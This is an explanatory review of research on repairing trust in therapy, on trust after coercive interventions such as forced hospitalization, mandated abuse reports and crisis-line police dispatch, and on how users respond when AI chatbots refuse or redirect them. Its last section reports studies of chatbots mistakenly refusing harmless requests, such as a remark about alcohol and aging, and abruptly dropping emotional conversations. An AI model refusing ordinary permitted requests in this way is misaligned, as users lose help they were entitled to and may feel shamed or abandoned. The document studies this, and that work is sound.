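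The experts agreed on validating the client's experience and exploring the rupture in the session in which it happened. They generally thought that pushing the client to change, for example by pointing out patterns in the client's behavior, thoughts or emotions, was less effective during the rupture but effective in later sessions. This advice does not rule out adjusting a task the client objects to. In the diary example, the therapist would ask what it was like to hear the question and save the remark about the client's mother for a later session. Safran and colleagues are also cautious about such remarks because of growing evidence that frequently linking the therapy relationship to a client's other relationships can do harm.

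The ratings are informed opinion and were not checked against client outcomes. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024) note in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* that researchers still lack precise evidence on which strategy works for which type of rupture. They also doubt that any single strategy would work for every clinician.

### Should some patients get no repair work?

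Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, propose that therapists decide at the start of therapy how much repair work a patient needs. The therapist would first assess how the patient handles strain in relationships. One suggested method is a structured interview in which the patient tells five stories about difficult exchanges with people who matter to them.

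Patients with severe interpersonal struggles would then get a therapy built around rupture and repair. Those who can form good relationships but find it hard to assert themselves or stay close to people would get another therapy, and the therapist would add repair work when trouble arises. Trouble might arise at the end of a short treatment, when the patient may see the therapist's departure as a rejection.

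Under Zilcha-Mano and Muran's proposal, patients who already manage relationships well would not get long explorations of ruptures. Zilcha-Mano and Muran expect these patients to have few ruptures, which the therapist could easily mend with surface techniques such as explaining a misunderstanding. The proposal comes from clinical experience and theory, and nobody has tested it directly.

### Training therapists to repair ruptures

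The most prominent program is alliance-focused training, which Muran, Safran and Eubanks developed. It teaches therapists to notice ruptures, tolerate the difficult feelings that come with them, and talk with clients about what is happening in the relationship (metacommunication). Trainees analyze videotapes of sessions, role-play difficult moments and practice mindfulness.

The training does seem to change how therapists and patients behave in sessions. Muran describes a study in which novice therapists first learned CBT and then had alliance-focused training partway through a 30-session therapy. One group started the training after session 8 and the other after session 16, which helped the researchers separate its effects from changes that come with time. Therapists became more affirming and expressive, and less critical and controlling. Their patients became more expressive, and less appeasing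 and dependent. One therapist recalled being afraid of a patient's anger and learning to tell the patient about some of that fear, which let the patient explore more deeply. This therapist was among those whose patients had changed most, so the example reflects one of the training's better results.

The two meta-analyses of repair seem to disagree about whether patients end up better off. The 2011 meta-analysis reported a large benefit, while the 2018 one found no significant effect. Most of the disagreement disappears when you look at what each one compared.

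| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Studies | People | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Patients before and after therapy | 8 | 376 patients | .65 | .46 to .78 |
| 2011 | Trained therapists and controls | 7 | 343 patients | .15 | .04 to .26 |
| 2011 | The same, without one outlier | 6 | 321 patients | .11 | .01 to .21 |
| 2018 | Trained therapists and a comparison group | 6 | 276 trainees | .11 | −.09 to .30 |

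The .65 figure shows only that patients improved during therapy with a trained therapist. Safran and colleagues acknowledge in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* that patients might have improved as much with an untrained one. When they compared trained therapists with controls, the effect was small. The outlier they removed tested therapy against no therapy, comparing 11 patients in therapy with 10 on a waiting list.

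The best estimate is the same in both years, r = .11, but the two analyses provide different degrees of certainty that the true effect isn't zero. At that size (d = .22), about 59% of the patients of trained therapists would do better than the average patient in the comparison group, compared with 50% if training made no difference. The 2018 interval runs from about 43%, which would mean training does slight harm, to about 74%.

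Some of these studies were also poor tests of training. One found almost no difference (r = .02) between a repair-focused therapy and two established therapies whose therapists also had supervision. That result doesn't show that attention to ruptures is worthless. In another, the therapists' skills got worse in some respects after training, and most never reached basic competence in the therapy they were learning.

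In the 2018 analysis in *Repairing Alliance Ruptures*, Eubanks and colleagues found that training was more strongly linked to outcome when fewer of the patients had personality disorders, when the training was closer to CBT than to psychodynamic therapy, and when the treatment was brief. The 2011 analysis shows a similar pattern. The correlation was .22 for short, mostly cognitive-behavioral treatments of depression and anxiety, and .04 for longer treatments of personality disorders or interpersonal problems, although this difference was not statistically significant. These characteristics largely went together in the 2011 studies, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

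The pattern raises doubts about alliance-focused training, which its developers tested mainly on patients with personality disorders. It also raises doubts about Zilcha-Mano and Muran's proposal to reserve the most repair work for patients with the worst interpersonal struggles. The pattern may arise because therapists need more skill with these patients than a training course can give them.

### What its advocates say, and a trial that could settle it

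Advocates of the training vary in their confidence. In their book on it, Muran, Eubanks and colleagues call it empirically supported and stress that it makes patients more expressive, which they regard as a key part of good outcomes. Babl and colleagues go further, writing in their 2024 paper that six studies have shown the training to improve both repair and patient outcomes. That is a stronger claim than the 2018 meta-analysis supports, even though Eubanks led that analysis and is one of the 2024 paper's three authors. Babl and colleagues are developing an online version in which therapists learn to spot ruptures in video scenarios, get immediate feedback from a computer, and record their own replies.

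Muran reviewed a wider set of training studies and judged the evidence "mixed". One of the better results came from a system that gives therapists feedback on the alliance and a tool for dealing with ruptures. It had a medium-sized effect on preventing treatment failure, though it is unclear whether or how therapists used the tool. A workshop on the alliance was linked to better attendance and better alliance ratings by therapists, but not to better ratings by patients or better outcomes.

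Some parts of the skill may be easier to teach than others. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a review that concluded therapists may learn to agree on goals and tasks more readily than they learn to form a bond. Boswell and colleagues consider it an open question whether everyone can learn to read what is going on in a session.

A large randomized trial in Germany should give a clearer answer about whether training helps. *Modified Alliance-Focused Training with Doubling as an integrative approach* (Gumz, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design, which involves 120 trainee therapists and 240 patients with depression at 17 training centers. Half of the therapists get a modified version of alliance-focused training that includes doubling, a psychodrama technique in which someone voices what a person in a role play may be feeling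 but has not said. The other half continue with their usual training. The patients do not know which group their therapist is in.

The trial's main measures are patients' own ratings of their depression and how many drop out, both at 20 weeks, with follow-ups to 36 months. Most earlier research on training instead measured therapists' skills, often by asking the therapists themselves. Gumz and colleagues, who include Muran and Eubanks, consider the existing evidence promising for dropout but unclear for symptoms. They warn that 20 weeks may be too soon to see an effect, since trainees get only one supervision session for every four therapy sessions.

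No results seem to have been published by early December 2026. The trial excludes people with acute suicidal plans or a suicide attempt in the previous six months, so even a clear result would not cover the patients for whom a helper is most likely to have to intervene.

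## Does trust survive when human helpers intervene against a person's wishes?

Trust often survives, but people may become less open about the thoughts that led to the intervention. According to therapists, most clients continue therapy after their therapist reports suspected child abuse. Many psychiatric patients trust their outpatient clinician as much after a hospital stay as before. Yet some people who keep going to appointments stop mentioning suicide. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys and interviews.

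Most ruptures studied in therapy research arise from ordinary work, such as a disagreement over a diary, which the therapist can drop. A helper who has called the police or filed a report cannot undo that, so any repair has to happen with the intervention still in place. These interventions are also harsher than a crisis referral, which the person can ignore, and are closer to escalation.

### Trust and openness after a hospital stay

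For *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* (2019), Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues anonymously surveyed 62 psychiatric patients around Cleveland who were in the hospital or had left it within the past six months. Nine said the stay had made them trust their outpatient psychiatric clinician less, 21 said more, and 29 said it had made no difference.

Answers about openness were more divided. Twenty patients said they were now less likely to tell a clinician about thoughts of harming themselves, 20 said they were more likely to, and 16 reported no change. Only nine had lost trust in their outpatient clinician, so at least 11 of the 20 who became less open had not reported losing that trust. Their guardedness would be hard to detect with an alliance questionnaire, and the average alliance score in this group was 4.32 out of 5.

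The survey provides little evidence about forced admissions, because 50 of the 61 patients who answered the question had wanted or agreed to be admitted. It probably also missed the unhappiest patients. Only 10 of the 167 patients discharged from the inpatient unit responded, and Aftab and colleagues regard their results as a best case. They also doubt that all of the patients' new openness reflected trust, since some may have disclosed more to avoid another admission.

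Interviews with people who had been hospitalized against their will give a bleaker picture. Jones, Gius and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization on youth*, interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been admitted this way at least once. Three quarters described harm to their trust, including an unwillingness to disclose suicidal feelings. Some hid these feelings from clinicians they continued to see. Those whose trust was harmed blamed hospital care that felt more like punishment than treatment, and staff who seemed to judge them. Those with more mixed experiences also reported benefits, such as more support from their families or better access to care.

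Many young people hide suicidal thoughts anyway. *Non-disclosing youth* surveyed young people who had thought about suicide in the past year and had access to a mental health professional, and found that 39% had not told that professional. Force therefore cannot explain all of the silence that Jones and colleagues found, though their interviewees did connect their silence to the hospital. Similarly, in *How do group workers respond to suicidal behavior?*, girls in secure residential care in the Netherlands gave fear of coercive measures as the main reason they distrusted staff and kept quiet. One girl whom staff had isolated after she cut herself said she would have preferred them to talk to her.

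Studies conflict on whether patients later seek help. Aftab and colleagues cite one in which people with a history of involuntary admission were more likely to avoid outpatient treatment for fear of coercion, and two in which patients who had felt coerced were no less likely to use services after discharge. A larger and more recent survey, *Institutional Betrayal in Inpatient Psychiatry* (2024), asked 814 former inpatients about harmful actions or failures to act by the hospital. Those who reported such experiences were less likely to trust mental health providers afterward, take part in follow-up care or enter a hospital voluntarily, according to Psychiatric News (2024). But people who already distrust providers may remember a hospital more harshly.

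The findings may conflict partly because some studies asked people what they feared or intended, while others checked whether they turned up. The young people in Jones and colleagues' study show that someone can turn up and still hide the most important thing.

### Feeling coerced and being treated fairly

Whether a psychiatric admission is legally voluntary is a poor guide to whether the patient feels coerced. Researchers use the term "perceived coercion" for a person's sense of having had little freedom, choice or control over their treatment. *Exploring Patients' Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission* (Silva, Bachelard and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2012 review in which about 25% of legally detained patients did not feel coerced, while about 25% of voluntary patients did.

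Silva and colleagues interviewed 12 patients in Switzerland, including one they call Alice, who was officially a voluntary patient. A junior doctor had asked whether she was willing to go into the hospital, adding that it would be nicer for everyone not to have to force her, but that she would be forced if she refused. The researchers use the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's distinction between offers and threats, which explains why this did not feel like a choice. Refusing a threat leaves a person worse off than they ought to be, while refusing an offer does not. Alice faced a threat, because she would have lost her liberty by refusing.

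People who feel more coerced in mental health care tend to have somewhat weaker therapeutic relationships. Lee and Seo (2021), in *Perceived Coercion of Persons with Mental Illness Living in a Community*, surveyed 185 users of community mental health services in South Korea and found a correlation of r = −.233 between perceived coercion and the quality of the therapeutic relationship. Perceived coercion was not significantly related to the severity of symptoms or to how well people understood their illness. The survey measured everything at one point in time, so a poor relationship may have made treatment feel coercive rather than the reverse.

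Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from its result. Even when a decision goes against them, people tend to feel less coerced if staff give them a chance to speak, explain the reasons, and treat them with respect. Silva and colleagues cite studies in which staff's treatment of patients during admission sometimes affected their experience more than formal coercion did. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of 26 interview-based studies, also found that involvement in decisions and relationships with staff were central to how patients experienced admission.

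This is probably the most useful finding here for anyone who must intervene, because it concerns things a helper can still change after the decision is made. The evidence is mostly correlational, though, and a patient who comes to agree with an admission may remember the staff as fairer than they seemed at the time. Fair treatment also does not make a mistaken decision right, and a helper's good manner could make an unnecessary intervention easier to accept.

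Patients who don't protest may still feel unfairly treated. Some of the Swiss patients resisted at first and found that this brought more restrictions. One, whom Silva and colleagues call François, flipped over a table to show that he did not want to be there. After moving to another unit, he changed his behavior and, in his words, "said the right things". Staff could easily have mistaken this for cooperation.

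### Clinicians who weigh trust against force

Some psychiatrists avoid compulsory treatment to protect patients' trust. Sjöstrand, Sandman and colleagues (2015) interviewed eight psychiatrists in Sweden for *Ethical deliberations about involuntary treatment*. Swedish law allows involuntary care when a patient has a serious psychiatric disorder, the need for care is imperative, and the patient refuses it. The psychiatrists' main reason against compulsion was that patients might lose confidence in psychiatric services, and they sometimes refrained even when a case met the legal criteria. One expected that a patient who kept her trust would accept help in future episodes.

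Another psychiatrist had respected a woman's refusal of treatment for depression, but said he could not have waited if the danger had been imminent, such as a suicide attempt planned for later that week. These psychiatrists were predicting what would happen to trust, and the study did not follow their patients to check whether they were right.

Patients can face pressure even without formal compulsion. One psychiatrist described telling patients that she was worried and was considering involuntary treatment if they did not agree to come in. Alice's doctor told her much the same. Sjöstrand and colleagues argue that such pressure may violate autonomy at least as much as a formal order, because the patient does not fully understand the conditions of the admission.

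Therapists who treat involuntary patients are more optimistic about the therapeutic alliance. Prytz, Harkestad and colleagues (2019), in *It's not a life of war and conflict*, interviewed ten experienced psychologists and psychiatrists in western Norway. All thought they could build an alliance with patients in involuntary treatment, and most found it relatively unproblematic. They tried to be open about their reasons, acknowledged the patient's loss of freedom, and left some decisions to the patient, such as the type of medication or when to sleep. With suspicious patients, they might talk about music or family first.

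The therapists still made the final treatment decisions. One of them wondered whether patients who went along agreed or had only accepted the therapist's authority to decide. Prytz and colleagues question whether this is an alliance, since the patient may not share the therapist's goals or accept the tasks, although the patient's bond with the therapist may survive.

The study has no patients' accounts to compare with the therapists'. *The Impact of Coercive Measures on the Therapeutic Relationship*, a review of research on nurses and patients in acute psychiatric care, concludes that coercive measures harm the relationship. In *Patients' experiences with coercive mental health treatment in Flexible Assertive Community Treatment*, several patients said they held back about psychotic symptoms because they feared forced medication, so their therapists might well have thought the relationship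 was going smoothly.

### When the law requires a child-abuse report

Therapists in many places must report suspected child abuse even if the client objects. *Mental health professionals' experiences reporting suspected child abuse and maltreatment* (Weinstein et al., 2000) surveyed 258 clinicians who had made such a report in New York State in 1993. The clinicians said that the report did not disrupt the relationship in more than 72% of cases, and that in many cases it helped the therapy. About 27% of clients either remained resistant or left soon afterward.

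Before making the report, most of these clinicians had told the client about it directly. Afterward, most did something extra, such as calling the client or scheduling more sessions. When clients were reluctant to continue, the reluctance usually passed quickly. This resembles repairing trust without withdrawing the intervention, but the survey did not test whether the extra contact kept clients in therapy.

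Other surveys suggest that the earlier relationship matters. *Therapist Reporting of Suspected Child Abuse and Maltreatment* (2001) covered 176 clinicians from the same state register and year. Outcomes were better when the relationship had been stronger, treatment had lasted longer, and the therapist had handled the report more effectively. *Effects of Legally Mandated Child-Abuse Reports on the Therapeutic Relationship* (Steinberg, Levine and Doueck, 1997) surveyed 907 psychologists across the United States. Predictors of what happened after a report included the therapeutic alliance, how explicit the therapist was, and whether the client was the suspected abuser.

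All three surveys asked clinicians rather than clients. A therapist whose client stayed is more likely to think the report went well and the relationship had been good beforehand.

Interviews with other professionals contain more accounts of damage. A health worker in *Understanding the roles of the healthcare and child welfare systems* said that after a call to the child welfare agency, the alliance is "kind of shot". Participants thought the damage was worst when caregivers felt accused. In *Tensions in the therapeutic relationship*, an Australian family doctor compared raising the subject of abuse to throwing a hand grenade into a long relationship with a family.

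These professionals cannot report on people who stayed away. Most of the clinicians in Weinstein and colleagues' survey said that explaining the limits of confidentiality had not deterred clients from starting treatment, but about 40% had not explained them until something reportable came up. *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, a study of adolescent survivors of sexual assault, found that mandatory reporting contributed to 16 participants' decisions not to seek formal help and was a primary deterrent for nine of them. They feared that others would find out and that they would lose control of what happened next.

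### When a crisis line sends the police

Crisis lines in the United States can send emergency services to a caller without the caller's consent, a step they call "active rescue". According to the Vera Institute of Justice, the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988) requires staff to use the least invasive intervention possible, but they must start an active rescue when a caller remains at imminent risk and is unwilling or unable to act to prevent their own suicide. An active rescue often involves police.

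Such rescues are rare. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* cites data from Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988, suggesting that about 1% of callers get one. Many more people may worry about them. In a survey of hotline users described by Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, 20 of 43 respondents named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling. Several had experienced a rescue they did not consent to, and everyone in that group said it was unhelpful. Respondents also described possible consequences such as losing a job or being outed to neighbors.

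Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) also draws on the experiences of people who have called crisis lines, focusing on coercive experiences. Trans Lifeline runs its own peer-support line and campaigns on this issue. Its report and the survey of 43 people can show what a bad rescue is like, but not how many callers lose trust. None of these sources follows a representative group of callers after a rescue to see whether they call again, or compares them with similar callers who had no rescue. They also cannot show how many lives the rescues saved.

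The evidence on police involvement in hospital admissions is mixed. In *The Influence of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Mental Health Help-Seeking*, a study of LGBTQ people of color, 27% had encountered police on the way to the hospital, and 74% of those reported a negative experience. People who had encountered police were less inclined to seek help in the future. In Aftab and colleagues' survey, patients whom police had helped bring to the hospital were more likely than others to say they would now disclose thoughts of self-harm. That group had only 17 patients, and the researchers suggest that some may have felt protected while others wanted to avoid being hospitalized again.

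The officers' behavior probably matters too. A participant in *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* described two encounters with police, neither of which the participant had chosen. In one, police jumped on, beat and handcuffed the participant without asking any questions. In the other, two officers "treated me like a person".

### Sharing control with suicidal clients

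Some methods try to make force unnecessary by giving clients a larger part in keeping themselves safe. The best known is the Collaborative Assessment and Management of Suicidality (CAMS), developed by the psychologist David Jobes. *Clinicians' Experience of Collaboration in the Treatment of Suicidal Clients* (Fogarty, Houghton and colleagues, 2021) describes the clinician sitting beside the client while they fill in a form together. The form covers psychological pain, stress, agitation, hopelessness, self-hatred and the overall risk of suicide. The two then write the treatment plan together, and return to the form at every session until the client has reported no suicidality for three sessions in a row.

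CAMS aims to treat people outside the hospital where possible, so immediate danger is the first concern. But the client gets a say in how the problem is described and what to do about it. The clinician sees suicidal thinking as an understandable, though harmful, way of coping, and looks for other ways to meet the same need.

The method may also help by calming the clinician. Fogarty and colleagues point out that fear of blame can push clinicians toward hospital admission or a controlling manner. The ten Irish psychologists they interviewed said the structure eased their anxiety. One felt able to ask the difficult questions while "bringing the person on board". Several randomized trials support CAMS as a treatment for suicidality, but they were not designed to test whether trust recovers after a clinician overrules a client.

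Suicidal patients can still negotiate some parts of their care in hospital. Awenat, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *A qualitative analysis of suicidal psychiatric inpatients views and expectations*, interviewed 20 suicidal inpatients in northern England about a proposed talking therapy. Based on the interviews, they recommend that therapists negotiate with patients how much to tell ward staff, and let patients set the pace. Patients may not be able to keep the danger secret, but they can still influence which details others hear.

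### Repair after force

People who have experienced coercion often want to talk about it afterward. *Factors and Processes Facilitating Recovery from Coercion in Mental Health Services*, a synthesis of interview studies, found that some still wanted to talk a long time later but felt that nobody was interested. Patients and staff thought that even a short talk over a cup of tea could help, and saw such conversations as a chance to regain trust.

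The closest thing to a test of repair after force is a randomized trial at six psychiatric clinics in Berlin. It involved patients with psychotic disorders whom staff had restrained, secluded or medicated by court order. As Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues (2020) explain in *Effect of standardized post-coercion review session on symptoms of PTSD*, half were to be offered a structured conversation meant partly to repair ruptures in the therapeutic alliance. The patient met a staff member who had helped decide to use force, and could bring someone they trusted. A moderator who had not been involved asked each side to describe what had happened. They discussed whether the patient understood the reasons for the force, what else staff might have done, and what the patient had wanted during and after the event. The patient could then put the conclusions into a joint plan for future crises.

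*Effect of standardized post-coercion review on subjective coercion* (Wullschleger, Vandamme and colleagues, 2021) found that offering patients a conversation to review the coercion had no significant overall effect on how coerced they felt. Women who were offered the conversation felt less coerced and rated their treatment as fairer, but men did not. This difference comes from a small sample and needs confirmation.

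The effect on trauma symptoms was more encouraging. Among the 82 patients who completed the questionnaires, those offered the conversation had fewer intrusive memories and less hyperarousal (being constantly on edge). Their average score for intrusive memories was 8.0, compared with 13.5 in the control group. Avoidance of reminders was about the same in both groups. Four of the 36 patients offered the conversation (11%) probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 13 of 46 in the control group (28%), but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

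Both results are uncertain because most of the randomized patients never took part. The researchers randomized 422 people immediately after the first use of force, when many were unable to consent, and asked for consent later. Only 109 agreed. Many of the others had left the hospital before anyone could ask them, and the researchers suspect that those who left as early as possible may have felt the most coerced. Some control patients also had informal conversations about what had happened, which would make the structured conversations look less effective.

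The conversation typically took place about a month after the event, because most patients had not been ready for it earlier. The experts advise exploring a rupture much sooner, in the session in which it happens. Eight patients said they had never had the conversation, although the staff had recorded that it took place.

Neither paper measures the alliance, so the trial does not show whether the conversation repaired the relationship. No other study described here tested that. Guidelines in Germany and Switzerland recommend such a conversation after every coercive measure, according to *Shared decision-making in post-coercion debriefing interventions in psychiatry*. *More coercion, less support* reports that estimates of how often staff actually offer one range from 27% to 93%.

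## What happens to users when an assistant refuses or refers them elsewhere?

Some users feel ashamed or abandoned when an assistant refuses a request or refers them elsewhere, although a few later decide the assistant was right. Some end the conversation, while others repeat the request or try a different chatbot. Two surveys found no sign that referrals get people to contact a crisis line or a professional. Yet chatbots that leave out crisis help, or drop it as soon as the user objects, may put people in danger. Most of this evidence comes from small groups of volunteers, public posts and simulated conversations.

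### How users and clinicians see refusals

The most detailed account is *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In August 2025 the researchers surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used language models for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

In the survey, people read descriptions of refusals and rated the psychological effect of each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both averages are close to neutral, but opinions differed widely. The standard deviation of the users' ratings was 1.92, close to the 2.0 expected from picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random.

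Both groups expected refusals to have better effects over days or months than within the same day, with average ratings of 4.07 and 3.49. These were predictions about other people's experiences, so they don't show that anyone recovered.

From the interviews, Tang and colleagues concluded that a refusal is an experience with five phases, which starts before the assistant declines anything.

| Phase | What users described | What professionals said |
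|---|---|---|
| Expectations | One man had come to see ChatGPT as a friend, partly from newspaper articles | No settled rules govern the relationship, so people project their own hopes onto it |
| The trigger | A remark about how alcohol affects people as they age got a reply that declined to give medical advice | A clinician would ask what the person was really looking for |
| The wording | Hard refusals felt shaming, and soft ones felt distant | Someone who already feels hopeless may take a refusal personally |
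| The referral | Advice to see a doctor felt patronizing | A referral is still the safest default |
| The aftermath | Some came to accept the refusal, and one switched to Gemini | The assistant does nothing to repair the relationship |

Many of these complaints are about mistaken refusals. The man who mentioned alcohol was chatting about getting older, and the refusal made him wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. Another person, who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide, asked about a prayer and was told that it could not break curses. A more accurate safety system would have helped these users more than a better apology.

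One woman said she preferred hard refusals, even though the first ones had made her feel ashamed. She found them "easy to identify", so she knew that something she had said had triggered the system. She called soft refusals "camouflage" because they place stock phrases inside paragraphs that seem to continue the conversation, and after a while she could no longer tell which words to trust. She thought newcomers might find soft refusals gentler. Her account suggests that the safe completions OpenAI now uses, which leave out part of an answer, could cause similar distrust, but she is only one experienced user.

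One man who saw ChatGPT as a friend was angry and sad when it refused to continue, and felt he was losing that friend. Looking back, he thought it "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance". He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, so the advice was easy to follow. Another man came to see the refusal he received as a machine trying to be safe, but he didn't get the help he wanted and still felt that nobody could help him.

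Professionals mostly supported referrals, but one said that giving only a crisis number can feel as if the AI is "hanging up". Another said that when she has to act on a client's suicidal intent, the client often feels that she has broken their trust, and some clients tell her they will not confide in her again. She can then try to rebuild the relationship, which she doubted an AI could do. But she was judging written descriptions of refusals, not conversations in which a model had tried to repair trust.

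Only 13 of the 32 users in the study had themselves been refused when seeking support, and the volunteers may have had unusually strong experiences. The researchers based the refusals in the survey on 18 news stories and social media posts, most of them negative, because people seldom write about a refusal that went well. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how the average refusal affects people.

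### Could the refusal itself do harm?

In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) propose the term Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm for the psychological harm a chatbot causes when it suddenly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons. They call the harm secondary because it comes from the safety measure rather than from the person's original problem.

Ni and Yang suggest that the feeling of rejection develops in stages. A user confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies and begins to feel safe. The user then reveals something more serious, which triggers a safety rule, and the chatbot switches to a script. To the user, this looks like someone pulling away when the user needs them most. Ni and Yang draw on attachment theory, which holds that early bonds with caregivers shape how people later respond to closeness and loss. They expect the effect to be worst for people with a history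 of rejection, trauma or depression, who may feel ashamed or abandoned and may then avoid both AI and human help.

The paper is a viewpoint and presents no new data. Its main example is an anonymized post on the Chinese social network RedNote, from a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" until a safety warning interrupted the conversation. Ni and Yang acknowledge that researchers still have to test the idea and the gentler refusal protocol the paper proposes.

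Several users interviewed by Tang and colleagues felt dropped after a refusal, which supports the first half of the proposed mechanism. The second half, that a refusal makes people less likely to seek help later, is still a hypothesis. It is plausible because some psychiatric patients stop mentioning suicidal thoughts after a forced hospital stay, but a refusal in a chat window is far milder.

It is unclear how often chatbots now abruptly end conversations with users who disclose suicidal thoughts. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with scripted users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and turned down every referral. After users declined help, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82% of their replies. But the researchers used a developer interface, and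 the apps most people use may respond differently because of added safety layers.

A chatbot can also withdraw gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025. In each of seven messages, the client revealed another risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt. The therapists then marked what each of the model's 829 replies contained.

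Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek some kind of support, but only 14% invited the client to say more. These invitations became rarer as the risk factors added up. By the seventh message, the model was about a sixth as likely to invite the client to go on as at the first, though it had become more likely to acknowledge the risk. Judd and colleagues worry that this pattern might make a person feel stigmatized, but they tested only one model and no real clients.

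### Do users leave after a refusal?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing chat logs to study how a refusal affects whether users send another message after the first reply. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations. Because chance partly decides which users are refused, the comparison resembles an experiment. A company could run an actual experiment by refusing some users at random, but it would then have to answer dangerous requests from the others.

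The logs covered 15 models, four of which appeared in two sets of conversations, making 19 cases. Thirteen of these had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, it had no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was about 10 points.

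Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. For an older model called Koala, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for the content of the requests cut this to about 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. The same could be true of people in crisis, so someone's silence after a referral does not show that the referral drove them away.

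Some users push back instead of leaving. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. Some of these users were determined to get an answer, while others were probably testing the model's limits.

These results are the best evidence so far that refusals cause some people to leave, but they apply only loosely to people in distress. The logs contain risky requests of every kind, including one for a violent speech for gangsters, and many of the users were enthusiasts trying out new models. Kireyev also looked only at refusals in the first reply, and someone who has confided in an assistant for weeks might be more hurt by a refusal, or more willing to forgive it.

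Leaving is also hard to interpret after a crisis referral, because the person may have left to make the call. It would be more worrying if people stayed but stopped disclosing, as some psychiatric patients do. None of these studies measured whether this happens, but the man who had talked about alcohol no longer felt that ChatGPT was on his side, which would be a good reason to tell it less.

### Do people follow crisis referrals?

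Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 adults in the United States who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline after their most memorable experience of this kind, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person, who wrote that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", became frustrated and went to sleep.

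Most of the others took a useful step. About 22% tried a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to someone they knew. One respondent described the chatbot as a bridge that kept them going until they could call their therapist in the morning. So people who ignore a helpline number may still accept other help.

The survey can't show that referrals never work. Only four of the 53 were actively suicidal, and the others may have had less reason to call. Even if all 53 had received a referral and the true rate of calling were about one in 20, the survey could have found no callers. The researchers also recruited people through Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and 79% were satisfied with their conversation. Someone who reached a crisis line through a chatbot's referral might not remember it as an experience with AI.

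A larger survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), compared different kinds of referral. Its 202 respondents were American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. A chatbot had at some point suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of respondents, and most of this group thought an AI should do so.

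But people who had received this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional after a conversation. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no association, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 1.86, so either a useful effect or a harmful one remains possible. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting someone the person trusted, with an odds ratio of 2.00 and an interval from 1.34 to 3.49.

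A person who has a supportive sister is more likely to mention her, which makes the chatbot more likely to suggest calling her, but the person might have called anyway. This makes it hard to conclude that chatbots should recommend friends instead of crisis lines. The most common reason people gave for using AI was that they did not want to burden or worry anyone (62%), so turning to a friend is hard for many of them.

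The survey also asked people to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. Their favorite was to acknowledge the person before showing standard crisis resources, rather than showing the resources at once. They disagreed about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

People at higher risk had a weaker preference for being referred elsewhere. Varadarajan and colleagues calculated how much higher each person ranked replies that offered resources or a human than replies that continued the conversation. The average difference was +1.30 ranks for people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those with such thoughts, and +0.07 for those with two or more signs of high risk. On average, the last group was nearly indifferent between the two kinds of reply, which does not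 mean that they rejected help.

Uptake is also low outside chatbots. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that many patients miss their follow-up care after going to an emergency department in a suicidal crisis.

### When the assistant becomes stricter

Users can also feel rejected when a company changes the model they talk to. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and some users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

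Many users objected to having no choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days. Having a say also matters to psychiatric patients.

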